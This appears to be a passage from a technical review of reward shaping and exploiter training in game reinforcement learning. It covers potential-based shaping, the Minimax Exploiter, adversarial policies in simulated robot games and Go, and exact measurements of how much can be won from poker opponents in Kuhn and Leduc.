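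Any position where an attempt stops counts as final, even if play stops only because it reaches a move limit. In the square-capturing game, a designer who deducted lost squares but forgot to clear the potential at the end would be rewarding the learner for territory held at the final move. A learner holding 35 squares at the limit would then receive 35 without winning, while a quick win with 10 squares would receive 30. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 when an attempt ends. The same position can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it.

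The γ in the added term must also match the learner's discount factor. If the designer uses γ = 1 in the four-round example while the learner discounts at 0.9, the added terms total −0.41 for four wins, −0.57 for two wins and two draws, and −1.46 for four draws. The last two should be equal, since both earn no reward in the game. In general, such a mismatch gives the learner a fraction 1 − γ of the potential for each step in a position, which brings back a small version of the repeatable bonus.

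Using different discount factors for training and for the shaping terms may be tolerable in practice. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a simulated factory with a discount factor of 0.95 but used 1.0 in the shaping terms. They judged the practical effect negligible, at least in their case, and noted that their deep-network learners had no proven guarantee of reaching the best strategy anyway.

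The potential can change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the added rewards still cancel if the potential subtracted when the learner leaves a position is the same as the potential added when it arrived. A single learner's best strategy and the equilibria among several learners then stay the same, even if the potential never stops changing. In a large game, a designer can therefore start with a rough potential and improve it as they learn more about the opponent during training.

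Converting an arbitrary bonus into one that leaves the best strategy unchanged is harder. Forbes and colleagues recount that a 2015 method seemed to do this until a 2022 analysis showed that its guarantee held only for the first action of an attempt. Their method covers bonuses that depend on the history of play, such as rewards for visiting unfamiliar positions. In two small grid worlds, it kept the agent from converging on a worse strategy and sometimes sped up training.

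### A safe potential can still guide badly

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the best strategy stays the same, and a learner may not find it in a limited number of games. If the potential scores bad positions highly, the learner heads towards them first and must then gather enough experience to learn that they are bad.

A sensible potential can also mislead the learner. Suppose a good move raises the potential from 50 to 50.4 and γ is 0.99. The added term is 0.99 × 50.4 − 50, or about −0.10, so the learner is penalized for making progress. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies such small changes as a limit on what potentials can do. It also shows that adding a constant to the potential can help when the game's rewards fit badly with the learner's starting estimates. Subtracting 50 from the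 potential of every non-final state would change the −0.10 to about +0.40. The constant doesn't change which strategy is best, but it can change which moves the learner tries early on.

How much shaping speeds up learning depends on the task. Ng and colleagues' grid-world learners reached their goals sooner with a good potential. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping terms on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally more, but they were much less sensitive to how heavily the designer weighted them. For games, the evidence has to come from direct comparisons of training with and without shaping, such as one in the strategy game Generals.io. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), researchers also don't yet know how quickly a designer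 can change the added terms during training without making the learner unstable.

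## Experiments with agents trained to beat one frozen opponent

The designer of an exploiter often has access to the frozen opponent's network, including its estimate of how good each position is. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) turned that estimate into an extra reward after every move. They compared their agent with exploiters that learned only from wins and losses and, in two of their four games, with exploiters also rewarded for fighting well.

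The aim was to speed up league training, the method behind the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar. In a league, a main agent trains against a growing pool of opponents. An exploiter trains against a frozen copy of the main agent until it wins reliably, then joins the pool so that the main agent has to correct the weakness it exploits. As the main agent improves, each new exploiter takes longer to train, which can hold up the whole league.

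### The opponent's estimate as a reward

The Minimax Exploiter's reward for a move is

R − αγ max Q(s′)

where R is the game's own reward and s′ is the position after the move. Q is the opponent's estimate of the reward it will go on to earn from each of its possible replies, and max Q(s′) is the highest of these. The discount factor is γ, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. When a move ends the game, only R remains. Suppose a win is worth 1, α is 0.1 and the exploiter makes a mistake that raises the opponent's estimate to 0.8. The exploiter loses about 0.08 immediately, whereas a reward for the final result would reveal nothing until the game was over.

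The formula relies on the game being zero-sum, so the exploiter should expect to lose whatever the opponent expects to gain. The opponent's estimate of its own gain would give the exploiter the value of every move if it were exact, but a frozen opponent formed that estimate while playing others, so it does not describe play against this exploiter. Bairamian and colleagues therefore keep the game's own reward and give the estimate a small weight.

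The added term also penalises the exploiter for reaching positions that the opponent wrongly rates as good for itself, which are some of the most useful positions for an agent looking for weaknesses. The term helps most with mistakes that the opponent already knows how to punish.

The added term could also let the exploiter collect a bonus repeatedly. If the opponent rates its position at −0.8 and α is 0.01, every move that keeps it there earns the exploiter about 0.008, and 125 such moves earn as much as a win. To prevent this, Bairamian and colleagues subtract the size of the worst possible reward from the negated estimate. In a game where a loss is worth −1, the estimate and its negation should both lie between −1 and 1. Subtracting 1 shifts the negated estimate's range to between −2 and 0, so the exploiter can no longer gain reward by prolonging the game. If the game has other rewards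 during play, they suggest recording the main agent's lowest estimate during its training and shifting by that amount.

They state that the reward is not guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged, with or without the shift. Unlike a potential-based term, the added term counts only the new position and does not subtract the old one. The penalties therefore add up over a game, and two sequences of moves that lead to the same result can receive different total penalties.

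The shift can even make a loss worth more than a win. Suppose the opponent rates every position as even and the shifted term has weight α = 0.01. Each move then reduces the exploiter's total reward by 0.01. Ignoring discounting, a win that takes more than 200 further moves is worth less than an immediate loss. This cannot happen in Connect 4, because a player makes at most 21 moves and the penalties total about 0.4 at most, which is too little to make a draw worth more than a win. In longer games the penalties can outweigh the benefit of winning, so the choice of α matters more.

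### Results in four games

The extra reward requires another network evaluation at each step, so Bairamian and colleagues gave all the agents in each comparison the same computing time instead of the same number of games. All the agents learned by a deep-network version of Q-learning.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, the frozen opponent played perfectly, and its estimate of each position was exact. The game's reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and α was 0.1. Over 30 minutes of training, the Minimax Exploiter learned much faster than the agent with only the game's reward. A perfect Tic-Tac-Toe player has no weaknesses, so neither agent could learn to do better than draw. The experiment therefore compared how fast the agents learned but did not test whether they could find exploits.

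The Connect 4 opponent looked only three moves ahead and otherwise played more or less at random, so its estimates were a poor guide to most positions. With α = 0.01 and 12 hours of training, the Minimax Exploiter again learned much faster than the ordinary agent.

Bairamian and colleagues also trained an agent that relied almost entirely on the opponent's estimate. They set α to 1 and the discount factor in the agent's learning rule to 0, so the agent considered only the immediate reward for each move. In Tic-Tac-Toe, where the estimates were exact, it did as well as the Minimax Exploiter, as one would expect. In Connect 4, where the estimates were imperfect, it averaged about −0.75, the score it would get by winning one game in eight and drawing none. Those estimates had helped when α was 0.01, but they did not work as the agent's main guide.

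The Atari Boxing experiment used a shortened fight, won by the first boxer to reach ten points. The frozen opponent had been trained against an agent that was itself trained against random play. One learner received a reward based only on whether it won or lost, a second was the Minimax Exploiter with α = 0.005, and a third received 1 point for every hit it landed. After three hours the Minimax Exploiter was well ahead of the win-or-lose learner, but the learner rewarded for hits did best.

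Hits are a good training signal in Boxing because a boxer wins by landing them and risks little by attacking. Bairamian and colleagues point out that being hit has almost no downside in this game. It gives the opponent points but does not weaken the boxer. The fight also stops when either side reaches ten points, so a learner that falls behind loses the chance to land more hits. The reward for hits is denser and more forgiving than the reward for winning because it also credits partial progress in fights the learner loses. Even so, a strategy that lands many hits is unlikely to lose badly.

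The largest experiment used For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, in one-on-one duels between identical knights. An agent could choose among 36 actions up to ten times a second. Bairamian and colleagues ran four leagues that differed only in the exploiter's reward. According to Ubisoft, the company that makes the game and employs several of the researchers, all four kept a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing:

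- The "vanilla" exploiter received nothing else.
- The Minimax Exploiter also received the opponent's estimate, with α = 0.01.
- The "aggressive" exploiter gained a reward for each hit it landed.
- The "defensive" exploiter paid a penalty for each hit it took.

An exploiter counted as finished when it won 85% of its duels against the frozen main agent. A new exploiter then started from scratch against the next version of the main agent. In 24 hours, the Minimax Exploiter's league produced 11 finished exploiters in each of three runs. The aggressive and defensive leagues each produced 9 in their best runs, and the vanilla league produced fewer. In a longer run of 100 hours, the Minimax league kept a modest lead, with 16 finished exploiters to the vanilla league's 13.

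The final main agents then played each other in 1,000 duels per pair. The Minimax league's agent beat the vanilla league's agent in 80% of duels, the defensive league's in 70% and the aggressive league's in 66%. The defensive league's agent lost to all the others, including the vanilla league's agent, which won 67% of their duels. The defensive league's exploiters had reached the required win rate more often than the vanilla league's, but the main agent trained against them ended up weaker, so exploiters that reach that rate quickly do not necessarily improve the main agent most.

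This comparison is only indirect evidence about the exploiters. It uses the best run from each league, and the main agents diverged during training, so exploiters in different leagues faced different opponents. None of the four games isolates the effect of strictness either. The Minimax Exploiter's reward keeps the original scoring of wins, draws and losses and adds an earlier signal, while the rewards for hits change both when the agent is rewarded and what the reward measures.

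### Simulated robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used a much stricter reward in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Their exploiters controlled simulated robots and received a reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. The frozen opponents, which they call victims, had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. The exploiters trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

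The experiments used four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids each try to be the last one standing in a round arena. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

The exploiter's best result came in You Shall Not Pass, where it won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker trained by self-play. The exploiter fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The exploiter in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground, and it beat most victims more often than the ordinary goalkeepers did.

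In Sumo Humans, an agent that falls loses at once, so the exploiter learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the exploiter won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. In Sumo Ants, the exploiter performed poorly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an ant's body gives the exploiter fewer ways to disturb what the victim observes, because the victim sees 15 numbers describing an ant's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's.

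Training succeeded in You Shall Not Pass even though the reward was rare at the start. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. If a new exploiter does about as well, it can expect to need more than 100 games to get its first win, which is practical in a simulator. A strict reward stalls training only if early successes are rare relative to the number of games the designer can run.

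The low win rates of random and motionless blockers also show that the victim did not lose simply because its opponent was unfamiliar. To find out how the exploiter won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the victim's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. This raised an ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the exploiter, the masked victim won 99% of games. The exploiter was therefore winning through what the victim saw, not by physically getting in its way.

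### When a draw becomes worth having

Gleave and colleagues' reward treated a draw as a defeat. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) instead trained an exploiter to maximise its own reward minus the victim's. In a strictly zero-sum game this changes nothing, as they acknowledge. But some games give both players the same penalty for a draw. Subtraction cancels these penalties, so the new reward is more forgiving in such games, scoring a draw as 0, halfway between a win and a loss.

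In Sumo Ants, Guo and colleagues' exploiter learned to jump out of the arena. Under the rules they used, a match is a draw if a player falls without having touched its opponent. The exploiter won or drew about 88% of its games this way, and almost all of those were draws.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) later tested both methods and one of their own against the same victims in *Imitating Opponent to Win*. Their method also subtracts the victim's reward, but it trains a second network to imitate the victim and gives the exploiter that network's prediction of the victim's next action. Each cell in the table gives the exploiter's win rate, then the share of games it won or drew.

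| | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | Bui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28%, 29% | 48%, 49% | 80%, 80% | 89%, 90% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38%, 38% | 56%, 56% | 68%, 68% | 67%, 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7%, 7% | 22%, 61% | 36%, 77% | 72%, 87% |
| Sumo Ants | 39%, 56% | 10%, 41% | 2%, 81% | 3%, 80% |

Gleave's method does worse here than in the original experiments, which reported the best of five training runs for each victim. The rules in Sumo also differed, since Gleave and colleagues had counted a fall without contact as a defeat for the player who fell.

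In Sumo Ants, the exploiter seems to have learned a strategy that was easy but weak. Moving from Gleave's reward to Guo's doubled the share of games that the exploiter did not lose, but its win rate fell from 10% to 2%. The ordinary opponent won 39% of its games against the same victim, so much better strategies existed. With 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the ordinary opponent averages −0.05 a game and Guo's exploiter −0.17. Jumping out of the arena is therefore not the best strategy even when a draw is worth more than a loss, but it is much easier to learn. Bui and colleagues report that draws were already common early in training with their own method, and they conclude that the method gave up wins to secure draws. The ordinary opponents had also trained for far longer, around a billion steps compared with the exploiters' 35 million.

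Agents trained with a forgiving reward did not always get stuck at draws. In Sumo Humans, Bui's method won twice as many games as Guo's, though both maximised the same difference in rewards. Better information about the victim was enough to turn many draws into wins there, but it had no effect in Sumo Ants.

In StarCraft II, Guo and colleagues' exploiter won 98% of games, while one trained by Gleave's method won 31%. They attribute the gap to the rewards players receive during a game. A player can collect many of these without harming the opponent, so an exploiter that maximises only its own total has little reason to attack the victim's weaknesses. Subtracting the victim's total from the exploiter's removes much of this problem.

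These comparisons change the learning algorithm as well as the pass mark, so they can't show the effect of the pass mark alone. Guo and colleagues' method estimates the victim's future reward separately and uses a new update rule. A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained exploiters against a frozen opponent and changed only the pass mark. Sumo Ants would be a convenient game for such a study, which could train two exploiters with the same algorithm and reward only one of them for draws.

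The closest recent example from that search is a two-player fighting game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that standard algorithms learned poorly from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The remedy was a weighted sum of damage dealt and damage received, with a bonus for winning. Adjusting the weights can also make the agents more or less aggressive, so the extra terms affect how the agents fight as well as how quickly they learn. However, the new reward changed the timing, the strictness and what was measured all at once, and the agents were not trained to exploit a single frozen opponent.

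### Whether an odd winning strategy is a shortcut

Whether an exploiter has found a weak shortcut depends on what the designer wanted. Gleave and colleagues wanted exploiters that win, and they rewarded winning. By this standard, a blocker that wins by lying on the ground has found a true exploit, even if it looks like cheating. It won 86% of games, so no other strategy could win more than another 14% against that victim. Its win rate is valid evidence of how exploitable the victim is.

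The verdict would be different if the designer had wanted a robot that can block a runner, because the reward would then have been a proxy for blocking skill, and the exploiter would have earned it without learning to block. The kneeling wrestler that won only 45% of games failed in a different way. It was far from a best response, since ordinary opponents did better against the same victim, but its reward was correspondingly low, and the designer would have seen from the training curve that something was missing.

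Guo and colleagues repeated the test of hiding the exploiter from the victim, which helps show whether the exploiter's strategy depends on its opponent. In Kick and Defend, the share of games that the victim won or drew rose from 14% to 94%, so the exploiter had been relying on the victim's reaction to what it saw. In Sumo Ants, the share barely changed, from 86% to 87%, because jumping out of the arena exploits a rule. Guo and colleagues found that strategies of this sort carried over to other victims better than strategies that confuse a particular victim. That makes them less useful for finding an opponent's weaknesses, since a strategy that secures a draw against almost anyone reveals very little about the opponent it was trained against.

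True exploits tend to be narrow, like always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner in You Shall Not Pass further against the fallen blocker, that blocker's win rate dropped to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the fallen blocker lost its skill against ordinary blockers. One that trained against both kinds did better, though it still lost to the ordinary blocker somewhat more often than before.

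Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on both retrained runners and found new blockers that won at least as often as the original one, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. The new blockers also beat the original runner. Retraining had removed one weakness and forced the new blockers to make physical contact, which is closer to what a human would call blocking.

How much the victim gains from retraining depends on how good the exploiter is. In StarCraft II, Guo and colleagues retrained one copy of the victim against their own exploiter and another against a weaker one from Gleave's method. The copy retrained against Guo's exploiter won or drew 89% of games against it and 99% against the weaker one. The other copy won or drew 87% against the weaker exploiter but only 4% against Guo's. Retraining against an exploiter that has settled on a poor strategy can therefore give the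 victim's designer false confidence.

Experiments on the Go program KataGo show how an odd exploit can hide a more serious one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the first exploiter won 99.9% of games against a frozen KataGo that played without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on score. The researchers added a rule that blocked the trick and trained again. The new exploiter used an unrelated attack, built around a group of stones that forms a loop. Against the patched KataGo, it won all 1,048 test games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at the latter setting.

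KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained exploiter using a larger loop still won 56% of games against the updated program, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

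## Exact measurements of exploitation in small games

In very small games, a computer can calculate the best response to a victim exactly, so a designer can measure how far an exploiter falls short of it. Without a comparison, the designer cannot tell whether an exploiter has found a weak shortcut or the best possible strategy. In Sumo Ants, the exploiter that jumped out of the ring was recognisably weak only because an ordinary opponent did better against the same victim.

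### Calculating what an opponent has to give

Researchers often use two simplified forms of poker. Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Either player may then bet one more chip, and the other must call (match the bet) or fold (give up the hand). If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The two players face only 12 different decisions in total. Leduc hold'em has six cards, two rounds of betting with a shared card revealed in between, and 288 different decisions.

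A program finds the best response to an opponent with a fixed strategy by starting from the last decisions in a hand and working backwards. At each decision, it lists the cards the opponent might hold and weights each possibility by how likely the opponent would have been to make its earlier moves with those cards. It then picks the move with the highest average payoff.

The "nit", one of the hand-written opponents in *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), bets or calls only with a king. A learner that acts first with a jack always loses 1 chip if it passes. If it bets, it wins 1 chip when the nit has the queen and loses 2 when the nit has the king, an average of −0.5, so betting is better. The best response, found by repeating this comparison for every card and seat, wins an average of 0.25 chips a hand. An equilibrium player averages exactly 0 against the same opponent.

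An opponent's ceiling is the average reward that the best response earns against it. Dividing a learner's average reward by the ceiling gives the share of the available gain that the learner has captured. When players take each seat equally often, the value of the game is 0, so the ceiling equals the opponent's exploitability.

In larger games, a trained exploiter's winnings are only a lower bound on the most that could be won from an opponent, so a learner's share of that maximum can look too high. Dewey and colleagues trained an exploiter that won about $12 per 100 hands from Solly in two-player Liar's Poker. An agent that won $6 per 100 hands would seem to have half the available gain, but its true share would be smaller if a better exploiter could win more than $12.

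### Why win rates and raw gains mislead

Suppose a Kuhn opponent never bets but always calls. Every hand then ends with the players comparing cards, so any strategy wins half its hands on average, however many chips it gains or loses. A learner that never bets breaks even. One that bets only with a king gains an average of a third of a chip per hand, the most possible against this opponent, and one that bets only with a jack loses a third of a chip.

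Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, point out that poor decisions still win some hands. They had three language models play Kuhn, Leduc and three other small games, and scored each decision separately, partly against a computed equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy varied its move with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent, but in 10 of these the model never did. A win rate could easily hide this. But closeness to equilibrium doesn't measure exploitation either, as the nit shows.

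Raw gains are also hard to interpret without knowing the maximum possible gain against each opponent. Murgoci and colleagues calculated what one of Kuhn poker's equilibrium strategies wins from each of their opponents. It wins similar amounts from a player that bets every queen but never bets a king (0.166 chips a hand) and from a player that always folds to a bet (0.144). The maximum possible gains are 0.217 and 1.000, so the equilibrium strategy captures 76% of the available gain against the first player and 14% against the second.

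For the same reason, a pass mark set in chips can be strict against one opponent and forgiving against another. In Leduc, an agent would have to win 96% of the maximum possible against the cautious "rock" player to reach a mark of 0.5 chips a hand. Against a player that moves at random, equilibrium play would pass without trying to exploit the opponent, because it earns about 0.66 chips a hand.

### AlphaExploitem: learning which opponent it faces

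AlphaExploitem plays sessions of 100 hands against one opponent and uses a record of the earlier hands to decide how to play the next. It learns from the chips it wins, with no pass mark. Murgoci and colleagues trained it against three groups of opponents:

- A small league of its strongest past versions, which pushed it towards sound general play.
- Hand-written weak players, seven in Kuhn and eight in Leduc, with faults such as betting too often or folding too often.
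- A changing collection of other past versions, which exposed it to faults that nobody had written in by hand.

They then tested it on the hand-written players from training and on new ones, seven in Kuhn and twelve in Leduc. The table gives average gains in chips (also called big blinds in the study) per hand. Each percentage is the average gain divided by the average ceiling, so the most exploitable opponents count most.

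| Opponents | Average ceiling | AlphaExploitem | AlphaExploitem without its record of earlier hands | Equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, from training | 0.41 | 0.38 (94%) | 0.09 (22%) | 0.08 (19%) |
| Kuhn, new | 0.20 | 0.10 (49%) | 0.03 (15%) | 0.04 (19%) |
| Leduc, from training | 1.53 | 1.10 (72%) | 0.54 (35%) | 0.41 (27%) |
| Leduc, new | 1.92 | 1.16 (60%) | 0.52 (27%) | 0.53 (28%) |

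In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won slightly more from new opponents than from familiar ones, but its share of the maximum possible winnings fell from 72% to 60% because more could be won from the new opponents. The raw winnings alone would therefore overstate how well its skill transferred. In Kuhn, its raw gain against new opponents looked flat throughout training, while its share of the maximum rose. Murgoci and colleagues explain that when little can be won from an opponent, a small gain can be a large share of what is available yet barely change the average in chips.

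The ceilings are hard to reach because they are calculated for a player who knows the opponent's strategy from the first hand, whereas AlphaExploitem has to infer it. However, the 49% for new Kuhn opponents is somewhat too high, because one of those opponents alternates between two strategies every 50 hands, and a player who followed the switches could earn more than the ceiling listed for that opponent.

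The gains were spread across opponents. In Leduc, the largest came from very aggressive players and bluffers, while the nit and the rock yielded few chips. A version trained only in the league, without the weak players or the record of earlier hands, won about 0.5 chips a hand from the familiar Leduc opponents, less than half as much as the full version.

By the end of training, AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player in Leduc. Murgoci and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to exploit did not weaken its general play. The evidence is weak, because in Kuhn the nit and the "maniac", an aggressive player, also break even against an equilibrium player, even though a best response wins 0.25 chips a hand from each.

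### StratFormer: a pull towards equilibrium

An agent that misjudges its opponent may do worse than if it had played the equilibrium. In *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), the training objective pulls the agent towards equilibrium play, and the pull weakens as the opponent becomes more exploitable.

StratFormer plays Leduc and trains in two phases. In the first, it plays the equilibrium strategy, with a random move 15% of the time, and learns to predict what its opponent will do. In the second, it plays its own strategy and learns to imitate a mixture of equilibrium play and the exact best response to the current opponent. The weight on equilibrium play is

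λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds a hand. An equilibrium opponent has ε = 0, so the weight is 0.35. For any opponent with an exploitability of 0.40 or more, the weight is 0 and the agent imitates only the best response. The training set contained 50 opponents, made by distorting the equilibrium strategy in various directions, and a tenth of the training sessions used the equilibrium itself as the opponent.

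Caen and colleagues tested the agent against twelve new opponents, comparing its winnings with those of the equilibrium strategy on the same deals. These are some of the results, with the weight that the formula gives for each level of exploitability:

| Opponent | Exploitability | Weight on equilibrium | Gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0.35 | −0.050 |
| Passive, mild | 0.15 | 0.22 | −0.058 |
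| Calls too often, mild | 0.23 | 0.15 | −0.171 |
| Passive, strong | 0.33 | 0.06 | +0.139 |
| Calls too often, strong | 0.53 | 0 | +0.013 |
| Loose and aggressive, strong | 0.60 | 0 | +0.193 |
| Maniac, strong | 1.26 | 0 | +0.821 |

The average gain over the twelve opponents was 0.106, about 23% of their average exploitability. The strong maniac accounts for nearly two thirds of the total gain. Without it, the average gain falls to 0.041, about 11% of the other opponents' average exploitability. The agent did worst against the player that mildly overcalled. Caen and colleagues suspect that the agent bluffed too much against an opponent that rarely folds.

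The weight λ also affects how forgiving the objective is. Equilibrium play often gains little from a weak opponent, but the agent gets credit for imitating it whenever λ is above 0. With λ fixed at 0.5 and no separate phases, the average gain was −0.042. With λ at 0, it was +0.102, but the agent lost twice as much to an equilibrium player as the full system did. Doubling the maximum weight to 0.70 and applying it to a wider range of opponents cut the average gain to +0.009. That version also lost more to the equilibrium player, even though a stronger pull toward equilibrium should reduce that loss. Each variant played only one test of 1,500 hands per opponent, so chance may explain some of the differences.

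### A limit on risk

A designer can also limit the agent's own exploitability directly. In rock-paper-scissors against the half-rock opponent, "always paper" gains 0.25 a round but has an exploitability of 1. If the limit is 0.2, the agent can play paper in a fifth of rounds and the equilibrium in the rest, gaining 0.05, or 20% of the ceiling. A better strategy with the same exploitability of 0.2 plays rock 33% of the time, paper 53% and scissors 13%, and gains 0.10, or 40% of the ceiling.

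Restricted responses find such strategies in larger games. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent follows a model of its observed behaviour with probability p and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. At p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Li and Huang (2026) calculated these solutions for several Leduc opponents in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, using an exact model of each opponent. Against one that called far too often, p = 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. Against a milder opponent, almost no gain was available at low risk, so no single value of p suits every opponent.

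In practice the agent has to learn its model of the opponent during play. Li and Huang's method starts with the equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 types of situation. It treats a habit as real only when the evidence shows that its frequency differs from the equilibrium frequency by more than 10 percentage points, and then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with that evidence. At set points it tries different values of p, calculates the exact exploitability of each resulting strategy, and plays only strategies within the limit. This calculation takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc. An error in the model can reduce the gain but cannot push the agent's exploitability over the limit.

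The method was tested on 24 frozen opponents, with ten random seeds for each. Every match lasted 800 hands, and the limit was 0.15 chips a hand. Gains are measured relative to equilibrium play and averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Share of ceiling | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response, opponent known | 1.169 | 100% | 24 | 6.11 |
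| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 19% | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p adjusted within the limit | 0.209 | 18% | 13 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response, p = 0.5 throughout | 0.193 | 17% | 13 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium until an exploit is shown to pay, then best response to the model | 0.034 | 3% | 11 | not given |

Adjusting p gained little over fixing it at 0.5, although the fixed version was not guaranteed to stay within the limit. Mixing whole hands of best-response and equilibrium play earned slightly more, but its exploitability was nearly 14 times the permitted level.

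A tight limit is strict about safety but forgiving about gain, since an agent can meet it while leaving most of the opponent's weakness unused. At a limit of 0, only equilibrium strategies qualify. A looser limit allows a higher best gain, so matching that gain is a stricter standard of exploitation. In tests on six of the opponents, raising the limit from 0.15 to 0.30 increased the average gain from 0.160 to 0.234. An agent may therefore earn a low share of the ceiling because its designer chose a tight limit, so a fair test would compare it with the best strategy the limit allows.

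A shortage of evidence also limited the gains. Half of the 24 opponents played the equilibrium except for one or two blunders, and the other half deviated slightly in many situations. With p fixed at 0.5, the average gain was 0.370 against the blunderers and 0.017 against the others. Confirming that an action's frequency has risen from 10% to 28% takes roughly 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 for each type of situation. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents would each have lost at least 1.30 chips a hand to a best response. The method gained nothing from them because the situations in which they blundered came up too rarely.

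### Opponents that repair their mistakes

The limit on risk matters most when the opponent can change its strategy. Li and Huang built an opponent that played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. Against this opponent, the agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

Even an opponent with no such plan may learn from its losses. In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) study a player who tries strategies in practice games, then selects one or none for the next game. If the player selects a strategy, its chance of winning that game must be at least a set target.

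One example uses a pile of eight stones. Players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent opens by taking two, and the player replies by taking two, which leaves four. The opponent can now force a win by taking one stone, so the player wins only if the opponent makes a mistake. If the opponent errs 80% of the time at first, and each visit to this position multiplies that chance by 0.95, the player can expect to win 64% of ten practice games but has only a 48% chance of winning the eleventh. The expected practice record would therefore meet a target of 60%, even though the strategy's chance of winning the next game is below it.

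Waiting for a convincing run of wins doesn't solve this. If the results alone decide when practice ends, an opponent that sees them can predict when that will happen and repair its mistake just before the game that counts. Lyu and Xu prove that no rule based only on the results can both avoid bad selections and reliably make good ones. Their own rule keeps a running score of the evidence that the strategy beats the target. It caps this score and adds any excess to a separate total. It selects the strategy once the total reaches a secret number drawn at random between 0 and 1.

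Secrecy makes practice expensive. Since the opponent might repair its mistake after any particular game, the chance of selecting at that moment must be no higher than the tolerated error rate. With a 5% rate, a rule that succeeds 95% of the time has to spread its selections over at least 19 possible moments. For a single strategy, the number of practice games needed grows in proportion to

q(1 − q)/(εΔ²)

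where q is the target, ε is now the tolerated error rate, and Δ is how far the strategy's initial chance of winning exceeds the target. For a strategy that starts at 70%, raising the target from 60% to 65% nearly quadruples the practice required. The strategy's advantage must also last that long. With a 60% target, a margin of 5 points and a 5% error rate, the proofs place the minimum number of games between 120 and about 125,000, so they show how the cost grows much better than they predict its size.

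The guarantee assumes that a repaired mistake stays repaired while the player keeps using the same strategy. In three simulated settings that met this condition, the rule selected correctly in 94.5% to 97.1% of runs. When the opponent's repairs followed the player's wins, a standard statistical test selected correctly in 53.3% of runs.

Lyu and Xu also replayed 21 recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between people and a program that learns how its opponent tends to change moves. Their procedure replaced the human player from round 101. With a target of 55% and 80 further rounds, it selected a strategy that still met the target in 8.8% of replays. With 200 further rounds, it did so in 1.6%. The procedure tested its first candidate for 32 rounds in the longer replays instead of 2, which gave the program more time to learn the strategy before the procedure could select it.

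## Experiments comparing win-only and shaped rewards in whole games

In games too large to compute an exact best response, researchers can compare two rewards by training an agent on each and having the agents play each other or a common opponent. Most of these experiments compare a win-only reward, which depends only on the final result, with a shaped reward, which adds terms during the game. The added terms change when the learner receives reward, and sometimes what the reward measures, but they rarely change the threshold for success. Most of the agents train by self-play, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about exploiters that face a frozen opponent.

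The most informative comparison comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game played on a grid. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and tries to capture the opponent's. Players gather armies by holding land and castles, and see only the cells next to their own. A game can easily last a thousand moves. Two projects with overlapping teams trained agents for this game, the first with a shaped reward and the second without one.

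### Shaping when games were scarce

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained a network to imitate strong human players from 16,320 recorded games. They then improved it by self-play with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent quickly settled into gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off.

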